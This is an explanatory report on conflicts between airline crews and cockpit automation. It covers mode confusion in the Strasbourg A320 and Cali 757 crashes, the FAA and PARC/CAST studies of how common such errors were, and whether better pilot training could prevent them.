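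A separate button in the middle of the panel switched between the modes and also changed the sideways steering. It paired vertical speed with heading, and flight path angle with track, the aircraft's actual path over the ground. The captain had been flying headings assigned by the controller, so the panel was in heading and vertical speed. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to the other pair before the final turn. The captain may have put this off because heading mode made it easier to follow the controller's instructions.

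### Calculating the two descents

The rate of descent equals the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. The commission used a ground speed of 170 knots, or about 17,200 feet per minute.

| Setting | Rate of descent | Angle | Height lost per nautical mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 degrees | 990 ft/min | 3.3° | 350 ft |
| 3,300 feet per minute | 3,300 ft/min | 10.9° | 1,160 ft |

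The second angle is close to the slope of about 11 degrees at which the aircraft hit the mountain. At this speed, the descent was 3.3 times as fast as the briefed angle required. The commission's report gives a factor of four because it compares 3,300 feet per minute with 800, the correct rate at a slower ground speed of about 137 knots.

### How sure the investigators were

The commission worked out the mode from the way the aircraft moved, because neither the flight data nor the voice recording showed which mode or number the captain had selected. On this flight, the autopilot would have held a steady nose-down command until the rate of descent came within 1,050 feet per minute of its target, and then eased off. For a target of 3,300 feet per minute, it would have eased off at 2,250, and the recording shows a jolt at about that rate. In flight path angle mode, even the steepest setting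 of 9.9 degrees would have produced the jolt at about 1,960, and the descent would have reached only 3,050. The commission concluded that the aircraft was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode.

It was much less sure how the number got there. It could not establish the reason with certainty, and it kept three explanations:

- The captain thought he was in flight path angle mode, because he had forgotten to switch or had pressed an identical button nearby. The commission called this "quite probable".
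- He knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled the digits he remembered from the briefing without thinking about the units. The commission also called this "quite probable".
- The mode button failed, or the panel passed a wrong value to the autopilot's computer. The commission called this "not very probable" in its analysis and "very improbable" in its conclusions.

The captain might also have spun the knob roughly, meaning to correct the value later. The commission thought this unlikely, partly because the knob would have had to stop by chance on the exact digits of the briefed angle. Reported incidents suggested that about once in every 100,000 flying hours, a crew confused the two modes and did not notice for some time. The known fault that corrupted a selected value was about ten times rarer.

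The confusion of units is the best explanation of the Strasbourg crash, but the investigators did not prove it. If the panel was faulty, the accident was an equipment failure, unlike Cali. The commission also could not show that the panel's layout caused the accident, although it thought the layout made such errors more likely. Flight International reports that Airbus's former chief engineer, Bernard Ziegler, was acquitted of charges relating to the design, and that the autopilot interface has since been changed.

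### When a machine could have noticed

At Cali, the first chance to catch the wrong beacon came roughly four minutes before the crash, after a pilot had typed R into the flight management computer but before anyone pressed "execute". To catch the error, a machine would have needed Rozo's position and the information that the crew meant Rozo, which the captain had said over the radio. The computer already had the position, and its stored route included ROZO as a holding point listed after runway 01. But it had no connection between the name the captain had spoken and the letter a pilot had typed.

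A machine that had only the destination to check against could have made a cruder check, since the new course led away from Cali. But crews sometimes fly away from their destination for good reasons, such as avoiding a storm, so the machine could have prompted the pilots to confirm that they meant to go towards Bogotá, but could not have determined that they were wrong.

At Strasbourg, the automation could first have detected the wrong descent angle when the captain started the descent, 58 seconds before impact. It would have needed the intended slope, which was on the chart and in the captain's briefing. It could then have used the ground speed to convert 3,300 feet per minute into an angle of 10.9 degrees and compared that with the 3.3 degrees the crew wanted. To catch a faulty panel as well, it would have had to check the value that reached the autopilot rather than the one shown in the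 panel's window.

The crew would have needed longer to detect the error from the aircraft's movement. The autopilot began a descent in the same way whether its target was 1,050 or 6,000 feet per minute, so at first the aircraft behaved much as the crew expected. Its descent rate did not pass 1,000 feet per minute until 14 seconds after the descent began, which left 44 seconds before impact.

These margins are longer than a ground proximity warning would provide. The crew at Cali had 13 seconds of warning. Air Inter had not fitted the system to its A320s, but the commission calculated that it would have sounded a useful alarm about 18 seconds before impact at Strasbourg. Four minutes is long enough for a crew to discuss a discrepancy. Even 58 seconds would have been enough to stop the descent if the pilots had believed the warning and acted on it.

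### When the crew's own goal is unsafe

At Strasbourg, the captain had briefed a safe goal, a descent on a slope of 3.3 degrees. On that slope, the aircraft would have passed the crash site at about 4,000 feet, roughly 1,300 feet above the mountaintop, even though it was left of its track. If the autopilot had shared that goal, the aircraft probably would not have crashed.

If the computer at Cali had turned the aircraft towards Rozo when the crew first asked for it, the aircraft would probably have stayed in the valley. But the crew would still have been hurrying through an approach they had not properly reviewed, at night, without knowing they had passed Tulua.

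Less than four minutes later, the same goal had become dangerous. At 21:40:56 the captain suggested, "why don't you just go direct to Rozo then, alright?" By then the aircraft was so far east that a straight line to Rozo led into the mountains, so it would have flown towards them even if the computer had selected the right beacon.

The crew also intended the descent that the automation was flying. The controller had cleared the flight down to 5,000 feet, and the aircraft kept descending towards that altitude throughout the wrong turn without either pilot trying to stop it. Levelling off at 15,000 feet, the altitude in an earlier clearance, would have kept them above every mountain around the valley, whichever beacon they were flying to. A system that checked only for differences between the crew's goals and its own would not have flagged the descent.

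The automation would have needed terrain data to detect that the aircraft was heading toward mountains. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, the Cali accident prompted the requirement for terrain awareness and warning systems on transport aircraft. These systems compare the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground, so they can warn a crew about high terrain ahead even when the automation is doing exactly what the crew wants.

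## How common were such conflicts, and why did crews not notice them?

Three crashes cannot show how often crews and automation work towards incompatible goals, because a conflict that a pilot notices and corrects within seconds causes no crash and usually leaves no record. Researchers in the 1990s therefore had to estimate how common these conflicts were from lists of incidents, pilots' own reports, simulator experiments and old accident files, all of which recorded something slightly different from goal conflicts.

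### The FAA's team

After Nagoya, the FAA set up a team to study how crews worked with the automation of modern airliners. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, and three university researchers advised them. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (FAA, 1996), covered Boeings from the 737 to the 777, Airbuses from the A300-600 to the A340, three McDonnell Douglas types and two Fokkers.

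The team had no time to do its own research. Its members read accident and incident reports, scientific papers and trade journals, and met with manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations.

Highly automated airliners had generally achieved a better safety record than the generation before them, and the team did not conclude that automation had made flying more dangerous. For jet airliners of all ages, the worldwide accident rate had stayed at about two to three per million departures for 20 years, but annual departures had almost doubled, from about 8 million to over 15 million. That meant roughly 30 to 45 accidents a year instead of 16 to 24, which was one reason the team wanted further improvement.

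Accidents are so rare that a hazardous design feature can be in service for years before it causes one. The team therefore also looked at incidents, common errors and difficulties in training. It rejected the argument, which it often heard from people in the industry, that a feature must be safe because it had never caused an accident.

Its members heard concern about mode awareness on every type of aircraft they studied. Mode awareness means knowing which modes are active and what they will make the aircraft do. The team gave several reasons why pilots lost it:

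- The annunciator shows modes as short codes, on the same screen as much more conspicuous pictures of the aircraft's attitude, speed and altitude. Some codes appear only briefly, and with the autopilot on, pilots are often looking elsewhere when a code changes.
- The same code can stand for different behaviour in different situations.
- On some aircraft, a mode button lit up when a pilot selected the mode, whether or not the mode had engaged.
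- There were too many modes. Pilots could choose among five for a descent alone. No airline that commented on this used every mode, but each mode had at least one airline that wanted it.

On some Boeing aircraft, the visible sign of a change could be as small as three letters. When the speed strayed too far from its target during a programmed descent, the code changed from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD". The new code meant that the aircraft had stopped following the planned path and would probably miss its next altitude restriction.

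Pilots of older aircraft had learned a standard order for checking their instruments. The team found no comparable routine for the new displays that included the mode codes. Some manufacturers and airlines wanted crews to call out every mode change, while others thought this would distract the pilots.

### Incidents before and after Strasbourg

The FAA team listed 24 accidents and incidents as examples. Two earlier ones closely resemble what probably happened at Strasbourg. In July 1988, an A320 crew approaching Gatwick meant to descend at three degrees, but the aircraft was in vertical speed mode and almost landed three miles short. In June 1990, an A320 pilot at San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. The crew caught the error only after the aircraft had gone well below its proper path and below the minimum altitude for that stage of the approach.

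In other cases, crews struggled against the automation for control, as at Nagoya. In September 1993, an Air France crew was landing a Boeing 747-400 at Tahiti with the autopilot off and the autothrottle on. At the point where a crew unable to land should break off the approach, the automation commanded a go-around and the autothrottle added power. The pilots pulled the thrust levers back to idle and held them there. Two seconds before touchdown, the lever for one engine moved to nearly full forward thrust, where it stayed until the aircraft stopped. The other engines were in reverse, and the 747 ran off the side of the runway.

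A conflict could also begin moments after takeoff. At Manchester in June 1994, the automation of a Britannia Boeing 757 started to level off at the selected altitude while the crew was still early in the climb. The autothrottle reduced power, and the flight director displayed a command to raise the nose. The speed fell towards the minimum for a safe climb before the pilots lowered the nose and recovered.

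Going by the team's brief descriptions, about half of the 24 cases involve a goal conflict. The rest include a crash after severe icing and another in which a blocked sensor may have given false airspeeds. The team chose the cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The summaries are also not always reliable. For example, the team wrote that the autopilot at Cali turned back towards Tulua, but the Colombian investigators found that it had turned towards the Romeo beacon.

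The team also printed extracts from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous accounts of problems from American pilots and controllers. "The autothrottle was adding power, and I was fighting it," one pilot wrote. The pilot switched the autothrottle off, took a moment to realise that nothing was controlling the thrust, and slowed until the stall warning came on. On another flight, a clipboard hit the go-around button, and the aircraft climbed about 400 feet before the crew stopped it.

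### What surprised pilots

To find out how common such experiences were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that the flight management system had modes or features they did not understand. Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, had earlier surveyed Boeing 757 pilots. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, the figures were about 55% and 20%.

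Earlier experience with highly automated aircraft helped. Of the 104 pilots who had never flown one before the 737-300, 72% were still being surprised, compared with 42% of the 19 who had.

Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so. If none of the pilots who didn't reply had ever been surprised, the true share would be about 10%. That is still a lot of pilots for one airline, but based on this survey, the real figure could have been anywhere from 10% to two-thirds or more.

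The researchers also asked for descriptions of specific incidents, which show that not every surprise was a goal conflict. In 54 reports, the computer rejected data, often because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. This was a nuisance, but the automation had not started pursuing the wrong goal. Other reports were closer to a conflict. About 60, the largest group, concerned the modes that fly a programmed climb or descent, whose actions pilots often could not predict or understand. Another 28 concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and 10 concerned difficulty in knowing which targets were active.

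One crew's account shows how an outdated entry could lead to a conflict. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the flight management computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots had worked out why and started down, they were well above the planned path. The computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to return to the path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

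Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 over 15 training sessions. The pilots soon mastered routine operations, but even in the later sessions many did not understand how the system's parts affected one another. They asked about the same things that had puzzled experienced pilots in the survey.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods used the problems from the survey and the training sessions to design an experiment around an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time in a training simulator that did not move. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours flying highly automated aircraft in airline service, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. During the flight, the researchers set tasks, introduced failures and asked the pilots what the automation was doing or would do next.

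Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach. The pilots as a group did much worse when they had to predict what the automation would do or get it to stop doing something.

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle |
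| Predict the two main autothrottle codes during the takeoff roll | 5 named both |
| State the height below which go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Explain how to leave approach mode after the aircraft has captured the landing beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Explain how the automation holds its speed on a programmed descent path | 9 knew |

Below 64 knots, the 737-300's autothrottle moves the thrust levers towards the takeoff setting. If a pilot abandons the takeoff by pulling them back, they will move forward again unless he disconnects the autothrottle. This would be a goal conflict, with the autothrottle adding thrust while the pilot was trying to stop. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection when they answered the takeoff question, although three corrected themselves when the researchers prompted them. The pilots were only describing what they would do,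 however, and some might have reacted correctly on a real runway when they felt the levers move.

Seven of the 20 pilots entered a new target at least once without engaging a mode that would use it. This happened 11 times in all. Five of the six trainees made this mistake. The other two pilots who made it were experienced and did so only once each, so most pilots probably learned to avoid it.

The researchers also switched off the glide path signal at about 3,000 feet during the final descent, which removed the glide path indication and the flight director bars from the pilot's display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. This was an equipment failure rather than a goal conflict, but it suggests that people can miss the disappearance of an indication from a screen they are watching.

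These error rates do not apply to ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods had filled the hour with situations they expected to cause trouble. But the experiment suggests that surveys miss some of the problem. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Pilots can spend years avoiding modes they understand poorly, so they may not know about the gaps they would need to report in a questionnaire.

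### When surprises are most likely

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew this research together. They concluded that an automation surprise is most likely when three conditions coincide:

1. The automation acts without an instruction from the crew immediately beforehand.
2. The crew's understanding of how the automation works has gaps that matter in the situation.
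3. The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The conditions make one another worse. On a long flight, a pilot looks at the annunciator when he expects a mode to change. If he does not know that an action or event will change the mode, he has no reason to look then, and a small change of code is unlikely to draw his attention. Sarter and Woods suggested that this happened at Bangalore, where the pilot probably did not expect his selection of a new altitude to change the mode. Weak feedback also keeps pilots from filling the gaps in their knowledge, because a pilot who never sees the mode change cannot connect it with what the aircraft did afterwards.

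The Nagoya accident fits all three conditions. The autopilots moved the stabilizer without a command, the crew did not understand the override, and no warning sounded. The Orly incident also fits, because the automation changed mode when the aircraft exceeded its flap speed limit.

Cali and Strasbourg fit Woods and Sarter's three conditions less well. In both cases the aircraft was carrying out an instruction a pilot had just given, so the first condition was missing. Woods and Sarter allowed for this by naming wrong inputs as another way for a surprise to begin. The three conditions describe when surprises are most likely, but a crew can get into serious trouble even when not all three are present.

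### Noticing the aircraft before the display

According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend. They seldom noticed it from the displays that showed what the automation was set to do. The FAA team reported the same pattern and inferred that the displays might not be good enough to help crews detect errors in time.

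Crews notice such conflicts late because, as in Funk's example of the wrong altitude, the aircraft's behaviour shows no sign of a conflict until the crew's goal and the automation's goal require different movements.

The two accounts are not independent, because the FAA team cited Sarter and Woods's research for its statement and both researchers took part in the team's work. Reports of surprises also leave out crews who saw the wrong code on the display and corrected it, since they were not surprised and had little to report. Displays may therefore have prevented more trouble than the collected incidents suggest.

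Researchers later gathered more direct evidence by tracking the eyes of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long flight in a full simulator, which included several difficult automation events. The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at the mode displays. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. In other cases they looked at the displayed mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

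*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this research, by Sarter and colleagues in 2007, as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it. The captain at Nagoya, for example, read the go-around mode aloud twice and still did not resolve the conflict. A pilot may also know the mode without having looked at it, perhaps because the other pilot has called it out, so a missed glance does not prove that the pilot was unaware of it. The stronger evidence in the 747 study comes from the researchers' records of what the pilots did and their tests of what the pilots understood about the automation.

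### Counts of task-management errors

Two other figures seem to provide what the surveys and experiments lack. *An Agent-Based Cockpit Task Management System* (Funk, 1997) reproduces a study by Funk, Chung-Di Chou and Das Madhavan, who looked for errors in how crews managed their tasks: starting or ending a task at the wrong time, failing to start or end it at all, or giving it the wrong priority. They found such errors in 76 of 324 accidents (23%) and in 231 of 470 incident reports (49%).

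The accidents happened between 1960 and 1989, so the earliest came long before airliners had flight management computers. The researchers read the abstracts of the official reports and removed accidents that were obviously unrelated to their subject, such as those due mainly to weather or mechanical failure. They found a task-management error in every one of the 76 that remained. This suggests that the first reading of the abstracts largely determined the result, although all 76 may really have contained such an error. Crews may also have mismanaged their tasks in some of the accidents the researchers removed.

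The 49% figure for incidents depends on which reports the researchers requested. They started with 99 reports of engine emergencies, 19% of which contained a task-management error, and 205 reports of aircraft flying towards terrain, 54% of which contained one. Partly because the second percentage was so high, they then requested 243 more reports about the last phases of flight. A different mix of reports would have produced a different overall percentage, so 49% is not an estimate for incidents in general.

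Many of these errors had nothing to do with automation. In one report, a captain who was worried about tornadoes told the flight engineer to request weather information during the approach, which delayed the engineer's checklist and disrupted the radio work. The captain had also set a course of 66 degrees instead of 33, flew through the landing beam twice and landed anyway. The crew mismanaged its tasks without any conflict between its goals and the automation's.

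Other accidents belong in both categories. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami was focused on a faulty landing-gear indication and did not notice that the aircraft was slowly descending. Funk, Chou and Madhavan counted this as a task given the wrong priority. The FAA team listed the same crash as an example of trouble with automation, because a light push on the control wheel had disengaged the mode that was holding the altitude. The crew still wanted to stay level, so their goal conflicted with what the automation was doing. The 76 accidents therefore include some goal conflicts, but nobody has separated them from the rest.

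### What can be said about frequency

The Air Transport Association, which represented American airlines, called for action against "commonly occurring" mode errors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). The evidence supports "commonly" in the sense that many pilots had encountered such errors, but it does not establish what percentage of flights or accidents involved them.

Voluntary reports cannot show how common these conflicts were, because they cover only events that somebody noticed and chose to describe, and they do not record how many flights passed without trouble. Asking for more reports could raise the number even if flying became safer. Crews also cannot report a conflict they never discover, for instance when a controller changes the clearance before the aircraft reaches the wrong altitude.

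After Strasbourg, the French commission estimated one unnoticed confusion of descent modes in every 100,000 flying hours, which is the closest figure to a rate for such conflicts. In a fleet of 50 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, that would be one or two cases a year. But the estimate covers only one kind of confusion and is based on reported incidents, so the true rate was probably higher.

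Harm was much rarer than errors. Woods and Sarter saw performance problems when they watched crews in simulators. They found that such breakdowns happened occasionally in airline service, mostly without consequence, and that only a few contributed to accidents. They thought that pilots' skill usually stopped a minor misunderstanding from growing, and that a disaster also required other factors, such as fatigue, poor coordination between the pilots or an unusual situation.

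The newer aircraft had a better safety record, but goal conflicts could still have been common on them. The FAA team noted that automation had removed some kinds of error and introduced others, so the total could fall even while conflicts with the automation increased. Given that record, returning to older cockpits would have been a poor remedy.

A proper count would require a record of both the crew's goal and the automation's goal on a large number of ordinary flights. Investigators can sometimes recover the automation's goal from the flight data, though at Strasbourg they had to infer even the mode from the aircraft's movements. They have no record of the crew's goal, so they must reconstruct it from the pilots' conversation, radio calls and control inputs.

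## Is better pilot training enough?

Most pilots catch a conflict with the automation before it does any harm, so training the others to do the same is an obvious remedy, and airlines can do it with the aircraft they already own. The researchers who criticised cockpit automation in the 1990s also wanted better training, but they doubted that it would be enough. They rejected the view that the accidents showed pilots misusing sound equipment.

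### The case for training first

Pilots often lacked knowledge that would have helped them, as the Nagoya investigation and Sarter and Woods's simulator study had both shown. A joint group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers reviewed 26 later accidents in *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). In over 40% of them, the original investigators had identified a gap in the pilots' knowledge.

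Other crews flew similar equipment safely, and some, like the A300 crew at Helsinki in 1989, recovered from the same kind of conflict as at Nagoya. Pilots also deal with faults routinely. Trained observers recorded aircraft malfunctions as a threat on about 20% of the ordinary airline flights they observed.

Training can also change faster than a fleet, since airliners stay in service for decades. After Nagoya, Airbus sent operators a warning letter within nine days, while the French authority allowed them two years to install the new software. Simulator practice prepares pilots much better than a letter does, and an airline can add it without taking any aircraft out of service.

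La Burthe blamed crews' use of the equipment more directly in a 1997 presentation on Airbus's view of human factors, referring to "clear misuse of automation" that had contributed to crashes of "trouble free aircraft". The quotation comes from Woods and Sarter, who cited it in order to disagree, and it is too short to show how much La Burthe expected of training. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft at Nagoya and Cali, so "trouble free" is accurate for those crashes, and the dispute is about whether the crews misused the automation.

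### Misuse or poor coordination

Woods and Sarter replied that these accidents were failures of coordination between people and machines. Their example was the mode error, which requires both a pilot who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes. At Strasbourg, the digits "33" would have produced a safe descent if the A320 had been in flight path angle mode.

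They thought blaming designers instead of pilots would achieve nothing. In their view, an accident has several contributing causes, each necessary and none sufficient alone. The Nagoya crash supports this. The crew could probably have avoided it if they had understood the override, and the modified autopilot would probably have disconnected in time even without that understanding. Either change could have prevented the crash, so calling it "pilot error" does not establish that training was the better remedy.

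The certification of the A320 shows how a design can depend on the pilots' vigilance. According to the FAA team, the similarity between the displays of descent angle and descent rate had come up before the aircraft was approved. The prevailing belief was that other displays would make up for any confusion and that crews would follow suitable procedures to monitor the descent. After the Strasbourg crash, the team concluded that this belief appeared to have been wrong.

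The coordination view also has a weakness, because an airline or a manufacturer cannot work out from it what to change. Better training is one way to improve coordination, and Woods and Sarter called for more investment in it, but they objected to treating it as a substitute for better design.

### Why courses leave gaps

Pilots had more modes to learn than their courses could cover. Woods and Sarter paraphrased one training manager's complaint about manufacturers: "They're building a system that takes more time than we have." Airlines coped by teaching a basic set of modes and leaving pilots to learn the rest on ordinary passenger flights. Pilots could then end up learning the easiest parts of the system in their courses and working out the hardest parts alone. This approach can work if the basic modes prepare pilots well for the others and somebody checks that the pilots keep learning,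 but airlines did not agree on which modes were basic.

Instructors also taught fixed sequences of button presses. These save time and keep students from being overwhelmed, but they help less when a flight departs from the plan. One airline told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that only one flight in ten went as originally planned and entered in the computer, because air traffic control changed something on the other nine. Trainers said that courses nevertheless concentrated on flights that went to plan and gave students little practice in returning to the intended path after leaving it.

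Rare combinations of problems are even harder to prepare for. A serious accident may require an unusual situation, a tired crew and several small errors, and no course can rehearse every such combination. Pilots may go years without meeting one in regular service. Instructors also have much less control over a lesson on a passenger flight than in a simulator, so pilots get few chances to learn what not to do.

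Economic pressure made the problem worse. The FAA's Advanced Qualification Program let airlines design courses around what their pilots needed to be able to do, instead of a fixed number of hours. The FAA team supported the idea but worried that airlines would use the gains to shorten training. Woods and Sarter, who had advised the team, also saw that when teaching improved, airlines tended to aim for the same proficiency in less time.

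Limited training time was not the only obstacle. One airline told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that it trained its pilots far beyond the minimum, yet they still had trouble understanding some of the systems.

Even pilots who have mastered the automation may struggle with it when they are busy. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle", in which the crew has more to monitor, discuss and decide as a situation becomes faster or stranger. Any reprogramming the automation needs tends to come at the same time. This happened at Cali after a late change of runway. Pilots who have shown in training that they know how to check a new route may still fail to do so under that pressure.

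### What the FAA team recommended

In 1996 the FAA team asked for changes in what pilots learned and in how airlines tested them. Its main proposals were:

- Manuals and courses should give examples of when to use the autopilot and when to disconnect it. They should also state when the autopilot or autothrottle will refuse to engage, disengage or change mode by itself.
- Pilots should become proficient in every function of the flight management system that they would use in service.
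- Courses should cover decision-making in unexpected events, using realistic scenarios that instructors updated from recent incidents.
- Pilots should practise recovering from unusual attitudes and full stalls, mostly in simulators.
- New crew members should start flying passengers only after they had shown that they could manage the automation.

The team also wanted more coaching and less pass-or-fail testing. Tests often included manoeuvres that pilots already performed regularly, such as landings guided by radio beams, and airlines built their courses around the tests. When the automation surprised a crew during a regular flight, the team wanted instructors to recreate the event in a simulator so that other pilots could learn from it.

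It called for course length to depend on the aircraft and the pilot's background, so that someone coming from an older cockpit would get more time.

The team warned that treating any one cause in isolation would "ultimately fail to fundamentally increase the safety of airplane operations", and might reduce it. One of its examples suggests how that could happen. When a design flaw is expensive to correct, a manufacturer may introduce a procedure to get around it. The procedure hides the flaw, which can become dangerous again if somebody later drops the procedure without knowing why it existed. Training that compensates for a flaw could fail in the same way.

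### What training and experience change

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group described one overseas study that directly compared two kinds of training course. In the new course, pilots learned to manage the flight path first by hand, then with the simpler automatic modes, and finally with those in which the computer does more of the work. They did the same flying tasks at each stage. A control group took a more traditional course.

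The pilots from the new course were better at anticipating and recognising the problem when the automation surprised them or the aircraft left its path, and they intervened sooner and more appropriately. The working group did not report how many pilots took part or how large the difference was. It said the study had limitations and did not generalise to the whole industry. The result is encouraging, but not enough to predict what an airline would gain by changing its training.

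Experience flying for an airline also seems to remove some basic mistakes. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, it was mainly the trainees who entered targets that went unused. The study did not follow the same pilots over time, so other differences between the trainees and the experienced pilots may have contributed to this difference.

In a Boeing survey of airline pilots around the world, which the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cites, many said that they had learned to use the flight management system mainly after their formal training:

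| Pilots' answers about the aircraft they currently flew | Share |
|---|---|
| Had repeated difficulty with flight management system tasks in the first six months | 61% |
| Felt adequately prepared | 25% |
| Learned to use the system in practice during line flying | 42% |
| Needed 3 to 12 months on the line to feel comfortable with it | 62% |

The survey measured how prepared pilots felt, which may differ from how well they flew. But it suggests that many of them were still learning the system while carrying passengers.

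### Knowing a mode and noticing a change

A pilot may know exactly what a mode does and still fail to notice that the aircraft has entered it. Airlines have tried to prevent this with standard callouts. *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008), by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of American regulators and industry, recommends routines such as "verbalize, verify, monitor". Pilots say what they have selected, confirm it on the display and then watch what the aircraft does.

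Observers' accounts of ordinary flights suggest that correct callouts and cross-checks do not fully protect crews from confusing modes. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group analysed over 2,200 accounts in which the observer had rated the crew's use of automation as poor, marginal or outstanding. Crews avoided confusion by knowing what a selection would lead to and discussing it beforehand in more detail than their procedures required.

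Knowledge can therefore help pilots notice more, because they know when to look. But the accounts do not prove that teaching anticipation would give every crew the same protection, since the crews who anticipated well may have been better pilots in other ways.

Knowing more about the automation doesn't make a small code on a display easier to notice when it changes unexpectedly. Even the experienced 747 pilots in the eye-tracking study often missed changes that the automation made by itself.

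Training can also focus pilots on the wrong things. Several airlines told the working group that their training had put too much emphasis on modes and not enough on the broader job of managing the aircraft's path.

### Teaching pilots to switch it off

Pilots do not always need to understand a problem to escape it. If the aircraft is not doing what they want, they can switch to a simpler mode or fly by hand. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team made this its central advice after studying 50 incidents of mode confusion or poor control of speed and height.

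In all 50 cases, the crew failed to return the aircraft promptly to its intended path. The team blamed inadequate training and knowledge, and automation that was unexpectedly unsuited to the situation. When crews did switch to another level of automation, they often made matters worse.

The team also compared the written policies of 16 airlines. The most common instruction was to use whichever level of automation best suited the task. The team pointed out that this helps only a crew that already understands what the automation is doing. It advised crews to move to more direct control whenever the aircraft leaves its intended path or speed, and to turn all of the automation off if necessary.

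That rule is easier to teach than the logic of every mode. But it depends on the crew noticing that something is wrong, and they may disconnect too late, as happened at Nagoya. The 50 cases are also weak evidence of how often crews succeed, because a crew that recovered at once had less reason to file a report.

The rule also depends on pilots being able to take over and fly by hand. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found errors in hand flying or use of the controls in over 60% of the accidents it reviewed. Almost every group it interviewed mentioned a possible decline in these skills, but few had direct evidence because airlines seldom measure them.

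*Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that one participant at a pilots' union forum described a contradiction in airline policy. Airlines expected pilots to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by hand, but normally required them to keep the automation on from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

### The record in 2013

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group set out to update the FAA team's 1996 study. Besides the 26 accidents, it reviewed 20 major incidents and 734 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, most or all of them from 2002 to 2007. It also used data that observers collected on 9,155 flights and interviewed eleven airlines, six manufacturers and a training organisation. Woods and Sarter were members, so the group's review was not a wholly independent check on their views, but Airbus and Boeing also had members in the group.

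| Problem | Evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error in selecting a mode | 26 accidents | 27% |
| Gap in the pilots' knowledge | 26 accidents | Over 40% |
| Gap in the pilots' knowledge | 20 major incidents | 30% |
| Error in using the flight management computer | 734 incident reports | 60% |
| Use of modes contributed to a poor or marginal rating for automation, in the climb or descent | Observers' accounts with such ratings | Over 40% |

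The 27% for mode errors is uncertain. It would mean seven of the 26 accidents, but the group wrote in an appendix to the same report that it had identified only two such errors. It may have meant two kinds of error, since the appendix's table lists two kinds. The group also noted that accident investigators might not have the data to identify a mode error, so either number could be too low.

These percentages cannot show whether training had made errors rarer since 1996, because the group selected events that involved control of the flight path and searched the incident database by keyword. The FAA team's study also gave no earlier rate for comparison.

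By 2013 the accident rate for commercial aviation was the lowest it had ever been. The working group gave pilot training part of the credit, along with better aircraft, procedures and safety data. But it attributed one of the clearest improvements, the lower risk of flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, to the terrain warning systems that regulators had required and to an increase in approaches that gave pilots vertical guidance.

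Progress on modes was less clear. Many airlines had emphasized mode awareness more in their courses, and some new cockpits showed certain selected modes or targets only on the main flight display, which encouraged pilots to look there. The group judged these measures "only partially successful". It recommended better training and procedures in the near term, but in the longer term it wanted manufacturers to design fewer, simpler modes and make mode changes clearer to pilots.

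### Errors that persisted despite training

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that pilots of all ages and cultures made wrong entries in the flight management computer, and concluded that training had not been able to eliminate these errors. In almost all the incident reports of these errors that it studied, the crew had not checked the entry against the clearance, and the pilots had not checked each other's work.

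In the Boeing survey, 99% of pilots called monitoring and cross-checking important skills, but only 47% said their recurrent training explicitly covered detecting and managing errors.

Daily experience may undo some of what the courses teach. The computers and their data are so reliable that skipping a check usually does no harm, and observers rarely saw a missed check affect the flight path. After hundreds of uneventful flights, the check can seem a waste of time. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious. The working group thought that adding more checks alone would not solve this.

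Airlines had not fully tried the training that researchers proposed, so the persistence of these errors does not prove that better training would fail. At the forum Rosenkrans reported on, Woods recalled that pilots were supposed to get more practice with non-routine events, according to advice from the mid-1990s. "We still have not taken this seriously," he said. Dave McKenney, who directed the union's pilot training programs, added that some crews lacked adequate training to handle automated systems, especially in demanding situations.

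There is reasonable evidence that training and experience teach pilots routine operation and reduce basic mistakes. One comparison also suggests that a better course can improve their response to surprises. There is much weaker evidence that training can make crews reliably notice an unexpected mode change or carry out a familiar check when rushed. The airlines involved in the Cali and Strasbourg accidents already had procedures that could have prevented or exposed the wrong entries.

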